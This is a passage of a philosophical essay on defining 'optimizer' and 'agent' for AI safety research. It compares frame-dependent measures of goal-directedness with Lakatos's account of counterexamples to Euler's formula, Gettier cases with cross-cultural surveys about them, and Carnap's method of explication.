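They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any correct explanation contains enough information to work out all her moves, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces those moves. Suppose that program takes 10,000 bits. The last three explanations add only a few instructions to it, perhaps 100 bits, so they are about as short as a correct explanation can be. The second explanation is the first with two reversals added, so it is only slightly longer. We therefore can't determine whether she wants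 to win or lose by preferring short explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's goals and errors would need many such details. This part is a conjecture. If it is right, a preference for simplicity favours the trivial explanations over the sensible one.

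Simplicity also depends on the programming language. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of the chess player is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a goal take few instructions.

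Yet people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity. Formal definitions of agency need them too. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally to changes, which rules out a chess player who reverses every goal. MacDermott and colleagues allow such reversals, as with the mouse that always avoids the cheese.

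MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial goals by letting the tester choose a set of outcomes that leaves out the system's own actions. The result depends heavily on this choice. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A live mouse always goes to the cheese, and a wind-up mouse always goes right. For each outcome in the first column, the table gives the two mice's scores in nats when the tester looks for the best-fitting goal that depends only on that outcome.

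| Outcome | Live mouse | Wind-up mouse |
|---|---|---|
| whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| the square where the mouse stops | 0 | 0.69 |
| the mouse's square and the cheese's square | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first two rows give opposite rankings, and the third doesn't distinguish the mice. The third outcome is detailed enough to reveal what each mouse chose and what it had observed, so a trivial goal is available again. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that we would learn little from a language model's score with respect to the text it outputs.

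The score also depends on how the tester lists the available actions. If the live mouse can move in eight directions and only one leads to the cheese, it scores ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the tester records only "towards the cheese" or "not towards it", it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures how much evidence of goal-directedness the chosen variables provide. A low score may only mean that the tester left out the outcome the system was pursuing.

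### Whether agency can still be objective

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also looks for agency in laws specific to the agent, arguing that an outside observer's stance doesn't explain how an action begins. But these laws hold at a "coarse-grained level", so unless the laws themselves determine that level, someone still has to decide which details to ignore.

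Kagan and colleagues' own classification has the same problem. The improved thermostat keeps a record of its settings. If we count the record as part of its rule, the thermostat changes its own rule and belongs in Class III. If we count the record as memory, the thermostat applies one fixed rule ("use whichever setting the record favours") and belongs in Class II. We can redescribe a learning network in the same way, treating its weights as memory and its update method as the fixed rule.

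However, a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a velocity of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the platform. Observers on the train and the platform don't disagree, because each can work out the other's figure by adding or subtracting the train's velocity. At everyday speeds, they also agree on some quantities without conversion, such as how fast two passengers are moving apart.

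Some measures related to agency have rules like this:

- When the second observer of the conical tank makes the lowest cell's weight four times as large, the score falls by log₂(4), or exactly 2 bits.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same non-zero number leaves MacDermott and colleagues' score unchanged.
- MacDermott and colleagues also prove an inequality. If a system's choices are connected to a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high. This is why no score in the last row of the table of mice is lower than the scores above it. It also means that a system that pursues a result next week must show at least as much goal-directedness towards the state of things tomorrow that leads to it.
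- Kenton and colleagues can translate a diagram of decisions and goals into a diagram of causes and back again without loss, under certain assumptions and with the same variables.
- *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* replaces some standard conditions in the theory of learning programs with weaker ones that stay the same wherever the boundary lies.

These rules don't yet let an observer take a "yes" on agency from one frame and calculate the verdict in any other. Knowing the train's velocity is enough to convert the velocity of everything on board, but an observer who redraws a grid needs the new weight of every target. Merging states also loses information, so someone who knows only that a mouse didn't go towards the cheese can't tell which of the other seven directions it took. Kenton and colleagues work through an example of removing variables from a diagram but leave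 the general case for later.

Kagan and colleagues' objection is therefore too strong, since a claim like "This thermostat adapts if its designers are part of the system" is true or false no matter who asks. But they do identify a real difficulty. If every system were an agent in some frames and not in others, and all frames were equally good, calling something an agent without naming the frame would convey nothing about it. Frame-dependence is harmless for velocity because physicists have defined the permitted frames and know what stays the same across them. Someone must define the permitted frames for agency before anyone can prove what stays the same across those.

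### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that the choice could depend on how well a frame helps an observer predict or explain a system. Samengo weighs the accuracy of predictions against the effort of making them. "The gas wants to gather on the left" is a simple and accurate description as long as the demon works every day. If the demon works only on weekdays, the description fails two days a week, and the observer has to add an exception. With enough exceptions, describing the demon becomes easier than describing what the gas wants.

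Testing a frame's predictions can show that it is a bad frame. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for cheese. One moves away from the cheese, and it might have a poor sense of smell or might be bluffing its rival. A model that treats the rival as part of the environment can't represent the bluff, and will predict badly if the mouse behaves differently when alone. But we can't use prediction to choose between the five explanations of the chess player, because they predict exactly the same moves. Which frame predicts best also depends on what the observer wants to predict.

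Kenton and colleagues recommend that a modeller know how to measure and change each variable. A variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition. These requirements exclude badly defined frames, but the thermometer's three diagrams all seem to meet them.

Preferring simple explanations helps exclude goals with a separate clause for every situation, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that we also need assumptions about what counts as a mistake. An observer who assumes that the chess player usually chooses moves that help her achieve her goal can reject the explanation that she wants to lose. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from the observer's understanding of people, not from the player's moves.

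A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* recommends a third approach, which is to use the system's own concepts. For the woman with the painting button, this means describing her goal in terms of paintings and using her beliefs about the button. MacDermott and colleagues hope to do something similar for neural networks by measuring goal-directedness towards goals defined over a network's internal activity.

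Stating the goal in the system's own concepts gives the observer less freedom to invent a convenient one, but it can't be done for a ball in a tank, which has no concepts. A network may have them, but researchers usually have to decide what to look for first, as they did when they trained a probe to find a map of a grid. They may therefore miss a concept that has no counterpart in their own thinking.

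A tester who can't justify choosing one frame over the others can still report the results from several frames and the choices behind each. For the two mice, the tester could report that the live mouse follows the cheese, that the toy keeps to the right, and that each scores zero for the other's goal.

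## What to do when a definition fails a case

If a definition still seems to misclassify a case after the tester has tried other reasonable descriptions of the case, the tester can drop the definition or respond in other ways. Mathematicians faced a similar choice in the nineteenth century, when they found counterexamples to a formula about solids. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) sorted their responses into types. He wrote the history as an argument between a teacher and pupils, with the real mathematicians in the footnotes.

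### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in *polyhedra*, solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2

For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Lakatos's teacher gives a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The cube becomes a flat network with 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, so it remains to show that such networks always give 1.
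2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. For the cube, it is now 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one, in an order that keeps the total the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A cube with a cubic hollow inside it is a counterexample to Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier found it after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

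One pupil wants to abandon the formula. Another replies that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron but two polyhedra, one inside the other, because a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid. Lakatos calls this reply *monster-barring*. As the other pupils find more counterexamples, the monster-barrer adds more clauses to the definition.

| Counterexample | V − E + F | Clause that bars it | Step of the proof that fails |
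|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | a polyhedron is a surface | 1 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | exactly two faces meet at each edge | 1 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing a corner | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | a path can join any two faces without passing through a corner | 1 |
| Solid with 12 star-shaped faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | the edges of a face meet only at its corners | 1 |
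| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | through any point, some plane cuts the solid in a single polygon | 1 |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | every edge has two ends | disputed |

The monster-barrer claims that he meant all this from the start. Tanswell (2018) gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that mathematical concepts have what Friedrich Waismann called *open texture*, meaning that their existing use leaves some possible cases undecided. If he is right, nobody's earlier use of "polyhedron" had settled whether it covered the hollow cube, so the pupils have to decide.

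A more conciliatory pupil accepts the counterexamples as polyhedra but limits the formula to polyhedra without hollows or tunnels. He has forgotten the joined tetrahedra, so he then limits it to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. Lakatos calls this *exception-barring*. The teacher objects that a list of exceptions may always be incomplete, while limiting the formula to a safe class may exclude polyhedra that satisfy it. An L-shaped block, for example, is not convex but satisfies the formula, since 12 vertices − 18 edges + 8 faces = 2.

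Lakatos prefers *lemma-incorporation*, finding the step of the proof that fails and making it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube fails at step 1. Removing a face from either the inner or the outer cube leaves the other closed, and a closed surface can't be stretched flat without tearing. The formula should therefore cover only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after a face is removed. This condition excludes the first five solids in the table and keeps the L-shaped block.

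The next counterexample is a small cube centered on a larger cube's top face, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This solid does stretch flat, but the exposed part of the larger cube's top is a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two. Step 2 fails, so the teacher adds the condition that any diagonal must divide its face in two.

These two conditions handle six counterexamples. They also explain why the formula fails for those solids, which the condition "convex" does not. A careful reader of the proof could have found both conditions without seeing any of the counterexamples.

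The method can still go wrong. A cylinder has no corners and so no diagonals. One pupil argues that it meets the second condition because it has no diagonal that fails to divide a face. The theorem's defenders answer that the condition always assumed there was at least one diagonal. Under the general rule Gregory Currie describes, if a counterexample meets every stated premise, someone has to find the unstated premise it violates and add it to the theorem. This is hard to distinguish from monster-barring unless the proof needs the premise. Here it does, since step 2 can't produce triangles without diagonals.

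The polyhedra may also be an unusually favourable example. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that Euler's formula turned out to mark a class worth naming, the polyhedra that can be inflated into a sphere. But it objects to Lakatos's view that proofs and refutations bring about such changes in concepts. De Benedetto (2023) compares the polyhedra with two other episodes in mathematics to show that concepts change in several ways.

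### The same choices for optimizers and agents

People who define "optimizer" or "agent" have responded to counterexamples in all of the following ways.

- **Reject the case.** *Defining optimization* does this with goals that an observer has fitted to whatever a system did. The tester needs a reason that would apply even if the definition had given the right verdict, such as that nobody could ever build the system.
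- **Redescribe the case.** One of Lakatos's pupils insists that the star-faced solid really has 60 triangular faces, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Similarly, a commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* suggested that the Go player wants to win by his own moves. This needs independent evidence, such as the player turning down an offer of help.
- **Narrow the scope.** Hubinger and colleagues limited their definition to systems that search, and *Selection vs Control* questions whether they were right to exclude control. Narrowing is reasonable if the tester can recognize the excluded systems and doesn't need verdicts on them. Someone worried about heat-seeking missiles does need one.
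- **Add a clause.** When Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, objected that the Earth's crust would count as downstream of an optimizer of Holiday Inns, a commenter added that the optimizer must have caused the system. A clause like this needs a reason of its own.
- **Use degrees.** Another commenter on Filan's essay suggested counting the environments in which a system succeeds. Degrees help when a sharp line would be arbitrary, but they can't correct a wrong ranking, such as a steel vault above a child guarding a bottle.
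- **Split the concept.** Demski separated selection from control, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. Roughly, a clean system has a distinct goal and separate machinery for pursuing it, while a messy one has a tangle of tendencies that add up to goal-directed behaviour. A split is useful if the two kinds call for different treatment. Engineers might find and edit the goal of a clean system, but a messy one may have no single goal to find.
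- **Accept the odd verdict.** Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers. This is reasonable if the definition does well elsewhere and the verdict does little harm in use.
- **Reject the question.** Flint declined to say whether the liver optimizes, and one of Filan's commenters claimed that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* takes a milder line about AI systems. It uses "motivations" only to predict a system's outputs, without claiming that anything inside the system corresponds to them. This is enough for someone who wants predictions, but not for Filan's engineers, who want to know what is inside the program.

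Lemma-incorporation is rarer because few of these definitions come with a proof. Kenton and colleagues' definition does, and when their procedure misclassified some systems, they could say which assumption of the proof each system violated. When there is no proof, a tester can instead examine the argument for using the definition. If the argument is that optimizers are dangerous because they find new ways to reach a target when someone blocks the old ones, a bottle cap shows which step fails, because it doesn't find new ways to reach a target.

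The type of error also limits the choice of repair. Adding a requirement can only shrink the class of optimizers, so it can remove a false positive but can't fix a false negative. For example, Filan's simple definition excludes the Go player with a master behind him, and including him would require weakening or replacing the definition's comparison.

### Signs of a bad repair

A repair is *ad hoc* if it does nothing except get rid of an awkward case. Three signs suggest this.

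The clearest sign that a new clause is ad hoc is that nobody can give a reason for it without mentioning the case that prompted it. The table's clause about planes has no apparent purpose except to exclude picture frames. Lakatos notes that it also excludes some dented polyhedra that satisfy Euler's formula, which the clause's inventor may not have noticed.

Another sign is that the repaired definition doesn't settle any new cases. One pupil sarcastically proposes to define a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. Richard Baltzer had seriously suggested much the same in the 1860s. The formula would then hold for every polyhedron, but only because any exception would no longer count as a polyhedron. "An optimizer is anything that raises some quantity, except for things that plainly aren't optimizers" has the same fault. To check for this fault, a tester can collect cases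 that weren't used in the repair, write down the expected verdicts, and see whether the new clause gets any of them right.

The last sign is that the number of clauses grows as fast as the number of cases. The monster-barrer needed six clauses to handle six counterexamples, while the teacher handled six with two conditions. Philosophers ran into the same pattern when they tried to repair the definition of knowledge after Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963.

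None of these signs is conclusive. Some modern textbooks still require exactly two faces to meet at each edge of a polyhedron, although the clause was first added to exclude joined tetrahedra.

### A repair for the bottle cap

To exclude the bottle cap, someone could add the clause "and was not designed by another optimizer" to the simple definition Filan criticized. This has some justification, since Filan attributes the optimizing to the cap's designer.

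The clause can mean that nobody planned the system, or more broadly that no optimizer produced it. The table shows how each reading applies to six systems that the simple definition counts as optimizers. Its entries depend on the assumption that natural selection and the training of neural networks are optimizers too.

| System | Expected | If nobody may have planned it | If no optimizer may have produced it |
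|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | no |
| Chess program | yes | no | no |
| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | no | yes | yes |
| Liver, as an optimizer of income | no | yes | no |
| Person trying to get rich | yes | yes | no |
| Trained network with an unplanned search inside | yes | yes | no |

Without the clause, the definition classifies three of the six cases correctly (the chess program, the person and the network). With the clause read narrowly, it also gets three right (the cap, the person and the network). With the clause read broadly, it gets only two right.

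The chess program is the clearest case that a clause about designers misclassifies. Suppose the program nearly always beats an opponent whom a random player would beat once in 1,000 games. It then scores about 10 bits, the same as the cap, and its programmers intended it to win just as the cap's designer intended the cap to hold water. The clause therefore can't separate the two. The relevant difference is that the cap's designer settled everything the cap would ever do, while the program compares moves in positions its programmers never saw.

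Worse, the broad reading of the clause would exclude the programs Filan was worried about, because training produces the hidden searches he wanted engineers to detect.

A further exception for designed things that compare options would make the chess program count as an optimizer. But comparing options would then be the only test for designed systems, and the rock would still count as an optimizer.

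One of Filan's commenters made the more promising suggestion that an optimizer must have some awareness of a system's state, at least two ways of affecting the system, and a connection between that awareness and its actions that tends to increase some objective. This excludes the cap, which senses nothing and can do only one thing, and the liver, which senses the blood but can learn very little about a bank balance from it. The commenter had those two cases in mind, but the same requirements also exclude the rock and include the chess program, the person and the network, so they classify all six cases correctly.

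They also include the thermostat, which some people would reject. Bubbles in boiling water count only if someone says that a bubble has the option of moving another way, and the commenter was content to leave that vague. The Go player is a harder case because, with Shin Jinseo ready to take over, playing well gives his side a lower chance of winning than playing very badly. To count him as an optimizer, the tester has to compare his moves assuming he won't be replaced.

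## Whether rounds of counterexamples lead to agreement

Definitions of knowledge, like most definitions of "optimizer" or "agent", have no proof that can be checked. Philosophers have spent more than sixty years finding counterexamples to definitions of knowledge and revising the definitions in response, so this history gives some idea of where that process leads.

### Gettier's case and the repairs

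*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963), a three-page paper, argues against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of its cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know it, because he has never counted his own coins, which are the ones that make it true.

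Philosophers responded by adding conditions to the definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* lists attempts to rule out false evidence, unsuitable causes, luck and *defeaters*, which are facts that would undermine the belief if the person learned them. Two further cases raised problems for most of these attempts.

One is the fake barn case. A man drives through a district where, unknown to him, the inhabitants have put up three barn fronts for every real barn, and the two look the same from the road. He happens to look at a real barn and thinks "That's a fine barn". According to *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, the case comes from Alvin Goldman, who credited it to Carl Ginet.

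The other is a diagnosis in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (1994). A patient has all the symptoms of virus X and a very high level of antibodies against it, and no other known virus fits, so his doctor concludes that he has virus X. The symptoms actually come from an unknown virus, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. But the patient has just caught virus X, too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or antibody level.

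| Added condition | Case that meets it | Why the case meets it |
|---|---|---|
| the belief rests on no false premise | the diagnosis | all the doctor's evidence is true |
| the fact causes the belief | the barn | the real barn causes the belief through the driver's eyes |
| a reliable method produces the belief | the barn | normal eyesight is good at recognizing barns |
| the person has no access to a defeater | the diagnosis | no evidence within the doctor's reach counts against it |

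A stricter version of the last condition requires that there be no defeaters, whether or not the person could find them. This excludes the diagnosis, since the doctor would withdraw it if she learned about the unknown virus. But some fact would always undermine a false belief, so only true beliefs can meet this condition. Zagzebski thinks this is too strict, because people are often justified in believing things that turn out to be false.

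### Zagzebski's recipe

Zagzebski argues that these failures were not a run of bad luck for the people proposing repairs. Anyone can construct a counterexample to a definition of knowledge as true belief plus something else, as long as the something else doesn't guarantee truth:

1. Find a belief that meets the extra condition but is false through bad luck.
2. Add an unrelated piece of good luck that makes the belief true.

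She uses the recipe against Alvin Plantinga, who required a person's faculties to be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair, in dim light, and believes her husband is in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, who she thought was in Australia. Her eyes are working as well as usual, and nobody is trying to fool her. Her husband is in the room, but on the other side, where she can't see him.

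Stronger justification makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them. Suppose Mary identifies the man in the chair 10,000 times and is right 99 per cent of the time. She is then wrong 100 times, and if her husband is elsewhere in the room on one in 20 of those occasions, five of her beliefs are true by luck. If she is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the expected number falls to 0.5. It reaches zero only if she never makes a mistake, or if her husband is never elsewhere in the room when she does.

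Adding a clause for each kind of mistake doesn't help either. If a general description covered everything that can make a justified belief false, a definition could use that description to rule out every such mistake, but justification would then guarantee truth again.

Zagzebski sees three ways a definition of knowledge can avoid such counterexamples. It can make justification guarantee truth, which few philosophers accept. It can make the link between justification and truth so weak that luck no longer seems to matter, and count Smith as knowing about the coins. Or it can include a clause about luck itself. That clause needs more work, because some luck doesn't prevent knowledge, as when someone overhears a secret by chance and still knows it.

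An article in Korean, *게티어 사례와 게티어식 인식적 행운* (2015), argues that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing cases like Gettier's. If the article is right, the recipe fails as a definition of a Gettier case, but it could still be a good way to find such cases, which is all that someone testing a particular definition needs.

### Repairing, giving up or overruling the verdict

Some philosophers have kept trying to fix the definition of knowledge, as the title of Turri's *The Gettier Problem Solved* (2011) suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no analysis of knowledge has been widely accepted.

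In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson gives up on breaking knowledge into parts, and instead treats it as basic and uses it to explain other things. He still makes proposals about knowledge itself. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, mentions his proposals that people should assert only what they know and that knowledge is the most general mental state a person can have only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are more specific states of this kind.

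Weatherson suggests that the original definition might be right and the verdict about Smith wrong. He points out that philosophers treat counterexamples differently in different fields. Most people feel that punishing an innocent person is wrong even if it would do the most good overall, but few philosophers think this immediately refutes utilitarianism. In the theory of knowledge, philosophers usually reject a definition because of a single case like Smith's.

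Weatherson proposes judging a theory by four standards. It should agree with most verdicts about cases, avoid unacceptable consequences, pick out something theoretically important, and be simple. "Justified true belief" does badly on the first standard, but may do better than its complicated rivals on the other three. He thinks people who once called whales fish were mistaken, rather than using the word in a different sense. Living in water turned out to be a less important similarity than others that most fish share.

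This doesn't let a theorist dismiss awkward cases at will. Weatherson says that a theory that contradicts nearly all our verdicts is false, that violating a strong intuition counts against a theory more than violating a weak one, and that a theorist should try to explain why the mistaken verdict seemed right. He also reports a good reply by Peter Klein, who says that some beliefs are justified, in a sense, because they are true, while others, like Smith's, just happen to be both justified and true. If these are two quite different things, "justified true belief" is less simple than it looks, and Weatherson loses his main reason for keeping the definition.

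Klein's reply uses the counterexample to show what is wrong with the theory, instead of just counting it as a failure. The bottle cap similarly shows that "makes a large difference to a quantity" covers both things that work towards a result and things that people have put there to produce one.

### Whether people share the verdicts

If people judge a case differently, a counterexample based on it may persuade only those who already share the intended judgment. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich raised this worry in 2001. Most of the Western students they asked said that the person in a Gettier case didn't know, but only 10 of 23 students with East Asian backgrounds and 9 of 23 with South Asian backgrounds agreed.

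Later, larger studies found much less variation. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, in their own languages. It kept the answers of 245, after dropping people who didn't consider the characters' beliefs justified.

In one of their stories, Paul's wife Mary is late home. He calls a hospital, which confirms that a Mary Jones has been admitted after a car crash, and he rushes out. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. The researchers asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. They then asked again with a different pair of answers: he knew, or he felt he knew but didn't actually know.

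When people chose from the second pair of answers, between 65 and 95 per cent in each country denied knowledge in this case and a similar one. Only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied it when asked the plain question. The researchers suspect that the usual Bengali word for "know" can also mean something closer to "believe".

Machery, Stich and colleagues, in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, then used the hospital story at 24 sites, in 17 languages. They surveyed 2,838 people and analysed the answers of 2,230. With the second pair of answers, a clear majority at 23 sites, usually between 70 and 90 per cent, denied that Paul knew. The exception was a group of only 21 Bedouins in Israel. With the plain question, most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and most of the Bedouins, said he did.

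The second pair of answers may lead people towards the philosophers' verdict, since they learn from it that someone can feel he knows without knowing. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the 2015 study seldom answered that a man looking at a red table in good light only feels he knows. But a definition of "know" is supposed to cover how people use the word, and the plain question is closer to ordinary use.

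Answers also varied with people's personality and with how reflectively they tend to think. The odds of denying knowledge were two to three times as high for people with the top score on a short test of reflective thinking as for those with the lowest score. More conscientious people were less likely to deny it. The result for reflective thinking gives some support to philosophers who trust careful judgement over quick reactions. It is harder to see why conscientiousness should matter, and Machery and colleagues argue that people who have no reason to prefer one group's verdict to another's ought to suspend judgement.

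Agreement about Paul doesn't extend to every Gettier case. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, studied an effect in which people deny knowledge more often when a character's evidence is only apparent than when it is authentic. Some of their results differed between the two countries. The verdict on the fake barn case is especially doubtful. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* notes that people's intuitions about it differ, and David Colaço and colleagues reported in 2014 that members of the public tended to say the driver knows. They also found that age affected the answers, though Machery and colleagues say that nobody has replicated the age effect. Two of the four repairs in the table above failed because of the barn case, so a philosopher who accepts the public's verdict has less reason to reject them.

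Research suggests that people apply some words about agency very freely. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. Nearly all described the shapes as living things with motives, saying for example that they were chasing or hiding. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported in 2008 that people find it natural to say that a company intends something, but not that it feels upset. Such studies show what people are willing to say, but not whether they would still call a triangle an agent after thinking it over, which is the judgement needed to test a definition.

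### A recipe for optimizers

Filan's Go player shows that there is also a recipe for counterexamples to definitions of "optimizer". Zagzebski's recipe uses two accidents to produce something that a definition wrongly includes, while Filan's uses only one, the master waiting behind the player, to produce something that a definition wrongly excludes. Both work because the definition measures something other than what people care about. The simple definition measures the difference a player makes, but people care about what he is working towards, and a circumstance outside the player can change the first without changing the second.

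The same kind of counterexample works against better definitions. Suppose someone puts a chip in Kenton and colleagues' mouse that would switch off its ability to learn if anybody changed the ice or moved the cheese. Nobody does, so the chip never activates, and the mouse finds cheese exactly as before. But the mouse would no longer adapt to such changes, so it no longer counts as an agent under their definition.

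Flint's definition has the same weakness. If a robot carries balls to the bottom of a valley, and a bomb will destroy the robot as soon as anyone disturbs a ball, the system no longer recovers from disturbances. But when nobody disturbs anything, the robot behaves exactly as it would without the bomb.

C. B. Martin raised this problem for a much simpler property in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), published in the same issue of *The Philosophical Quarterly* as Zagzebski's paper. People might define a live wire as one that would pass a current if a conductor touched it. Martin imagined a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live now, but it doesn't meet the definition. The same kind of example threatens any definition based only on what a system would do, because someone can add a device that changes what the system would do without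 changing what the system does now.

A defender can answer that the chip isn't part of the mouse, and that the mouse would adapt without it. This answer is reasonable if the chip was added yesterday, but less clearly so if the mouse was instead born with a gene that has the same effect. The dispute is then about where the mouse's boundary lies.

The trick doesn't work on structural definitions, since a chip that never activates doesn't affect whether the mouse's brain compares routes. But these definitions have a different problem, which is that a system can pursue an outcome without searching for it, as the network that heads for the nearest key does.

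Weatherson offers another comparison between knowledge and optimizers, using William Ramsey's test for *cluster concepts*. A cluster concept applies to anything that has enough features from a list, with no single feature required. If a word expresses such a concept, critics of a proposed definition should easily find things that the word covers and the definition leaves out. Wittgenstein's objections to definitions of "game" are all of this kind. Nearly all the counterexamples to definitions of knowledge are instead cases that fit the definition but aren't knowledge, which Weatherson takes as evidence that knowledge is not a cluster concept.

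Some definitions of "optimizer" wrongly include the bottle cap and the liver, and some wrongly exclude the Go player, the solver that finds a minimum by calculus and the key-seeking network. By Ramsey's test, "optimizer" is more like "game" than "knowledge" is. If it is a cluster concept, probably no short definition matches every verdict, and further rounds of repair won't find one.

### Checking the record

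If counterexamples are bringing people closer to agreement about optimizers, we would expect people to dispute fewer cases over time and later definitions to handle every case that earlier ones did. If the disagreement is only moving to other questions, we would expect people to accept the same facts about a case but start arguing about frames, degrees or purposes.

The table compares four definitions on five cases from the earlier debates. "Right" means the result matches the verdict most participants seem to hold.

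| Case and expected verdict | Simple difference (criticized in 2018) | Internal search (2019) | Convergence (2020) | Adaptation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap: no | wrong | right | right | right |
| Liver, as an optimizer of income: no | wrong | right | no verdict | right |
| Go player with a master behind him: yes | wrong | right | right against weaker opponents | right |
| Solver that uses calculus: yes | right | wrong | wrong | excluded, but it defines agents |
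| Person trying to get rich: yes | right | disputed | right | right |

The later definitions do better on the cases where the simple one failed. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan says Flint's definition handles the Go player, though maybe only if the opponent is weaker. That qualification matters because someone who plays hard against a champion and always loses is still trying to win, even though the room tends towards his defeat.

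The later definitions also exclude the solver, which the simple definition correctly included. Kenton and colleagues can reply that they never meant to define optimizers and that few people would call the solver an agent. This is a fair defence, but it means the improvement from left to right comes partly from switching from defining optimizers to defining agents.

People agree more about cases than about definitions. Filan, Hubinger and colleagues, Flint and the Dovetail group all deny that the bottle cap is an optimizer, but for different reasons. Dovetail still lists it as a difficult case because a good definition has to exclude it for the right reason. The number of disputed cases hasn't clearly fallen, and papers published in 2025 and 2026 still classify thermostats differently.

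In his later review, Filan wrote that he knew of no adequate definition and that his argument had not started a fruitful public conversation. He thought any value it had came from changing how other people think about optimization. He wrote this before Flint's essay appeared, so it doesn't count against the later definitions. But he had asked for a definition that engineers could check against a program's code without running it, and the definitions from Flint and from Kenton and colleagues both depend on what a system would do in other circumstances. More recently, Dovetail stated that the field has no accepted formal definition.

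Plenty of evidence shows that the subject of the disagreement has changed. The comment on the Go player starts with whether he is optimizing to win and ends with how anyone could find the concepts a system uses to represent the world. The argument about the liver ended with an answer that depended on how much chemistry the observer knew.

Moving a disagreement can still be useful if the new question is easier to answer. People who agree on every fact about thermostats still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. They do agree about whether it would adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, and about whether the thermostat and its designers together would adapt. In the Go player's case, the new question was harder. Anyone watching can see that he is trying to win, but nobody has a general method for finding the concepts that a system uses.

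## Choosing a definition for its usefulness

Two engineers who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may still agree about which definition of "agent" would help them find dangerous programs. Rudolf Carnap described a method for choosing definitions on this basis in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The method, explication, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. Carnap judged the replacement by four criteria:

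- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap permits considerable differences.
- *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it appears in many general laws or theorems.
- *Simplicity*: its definition and its laws are simple. Carnap used this mainly to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three.

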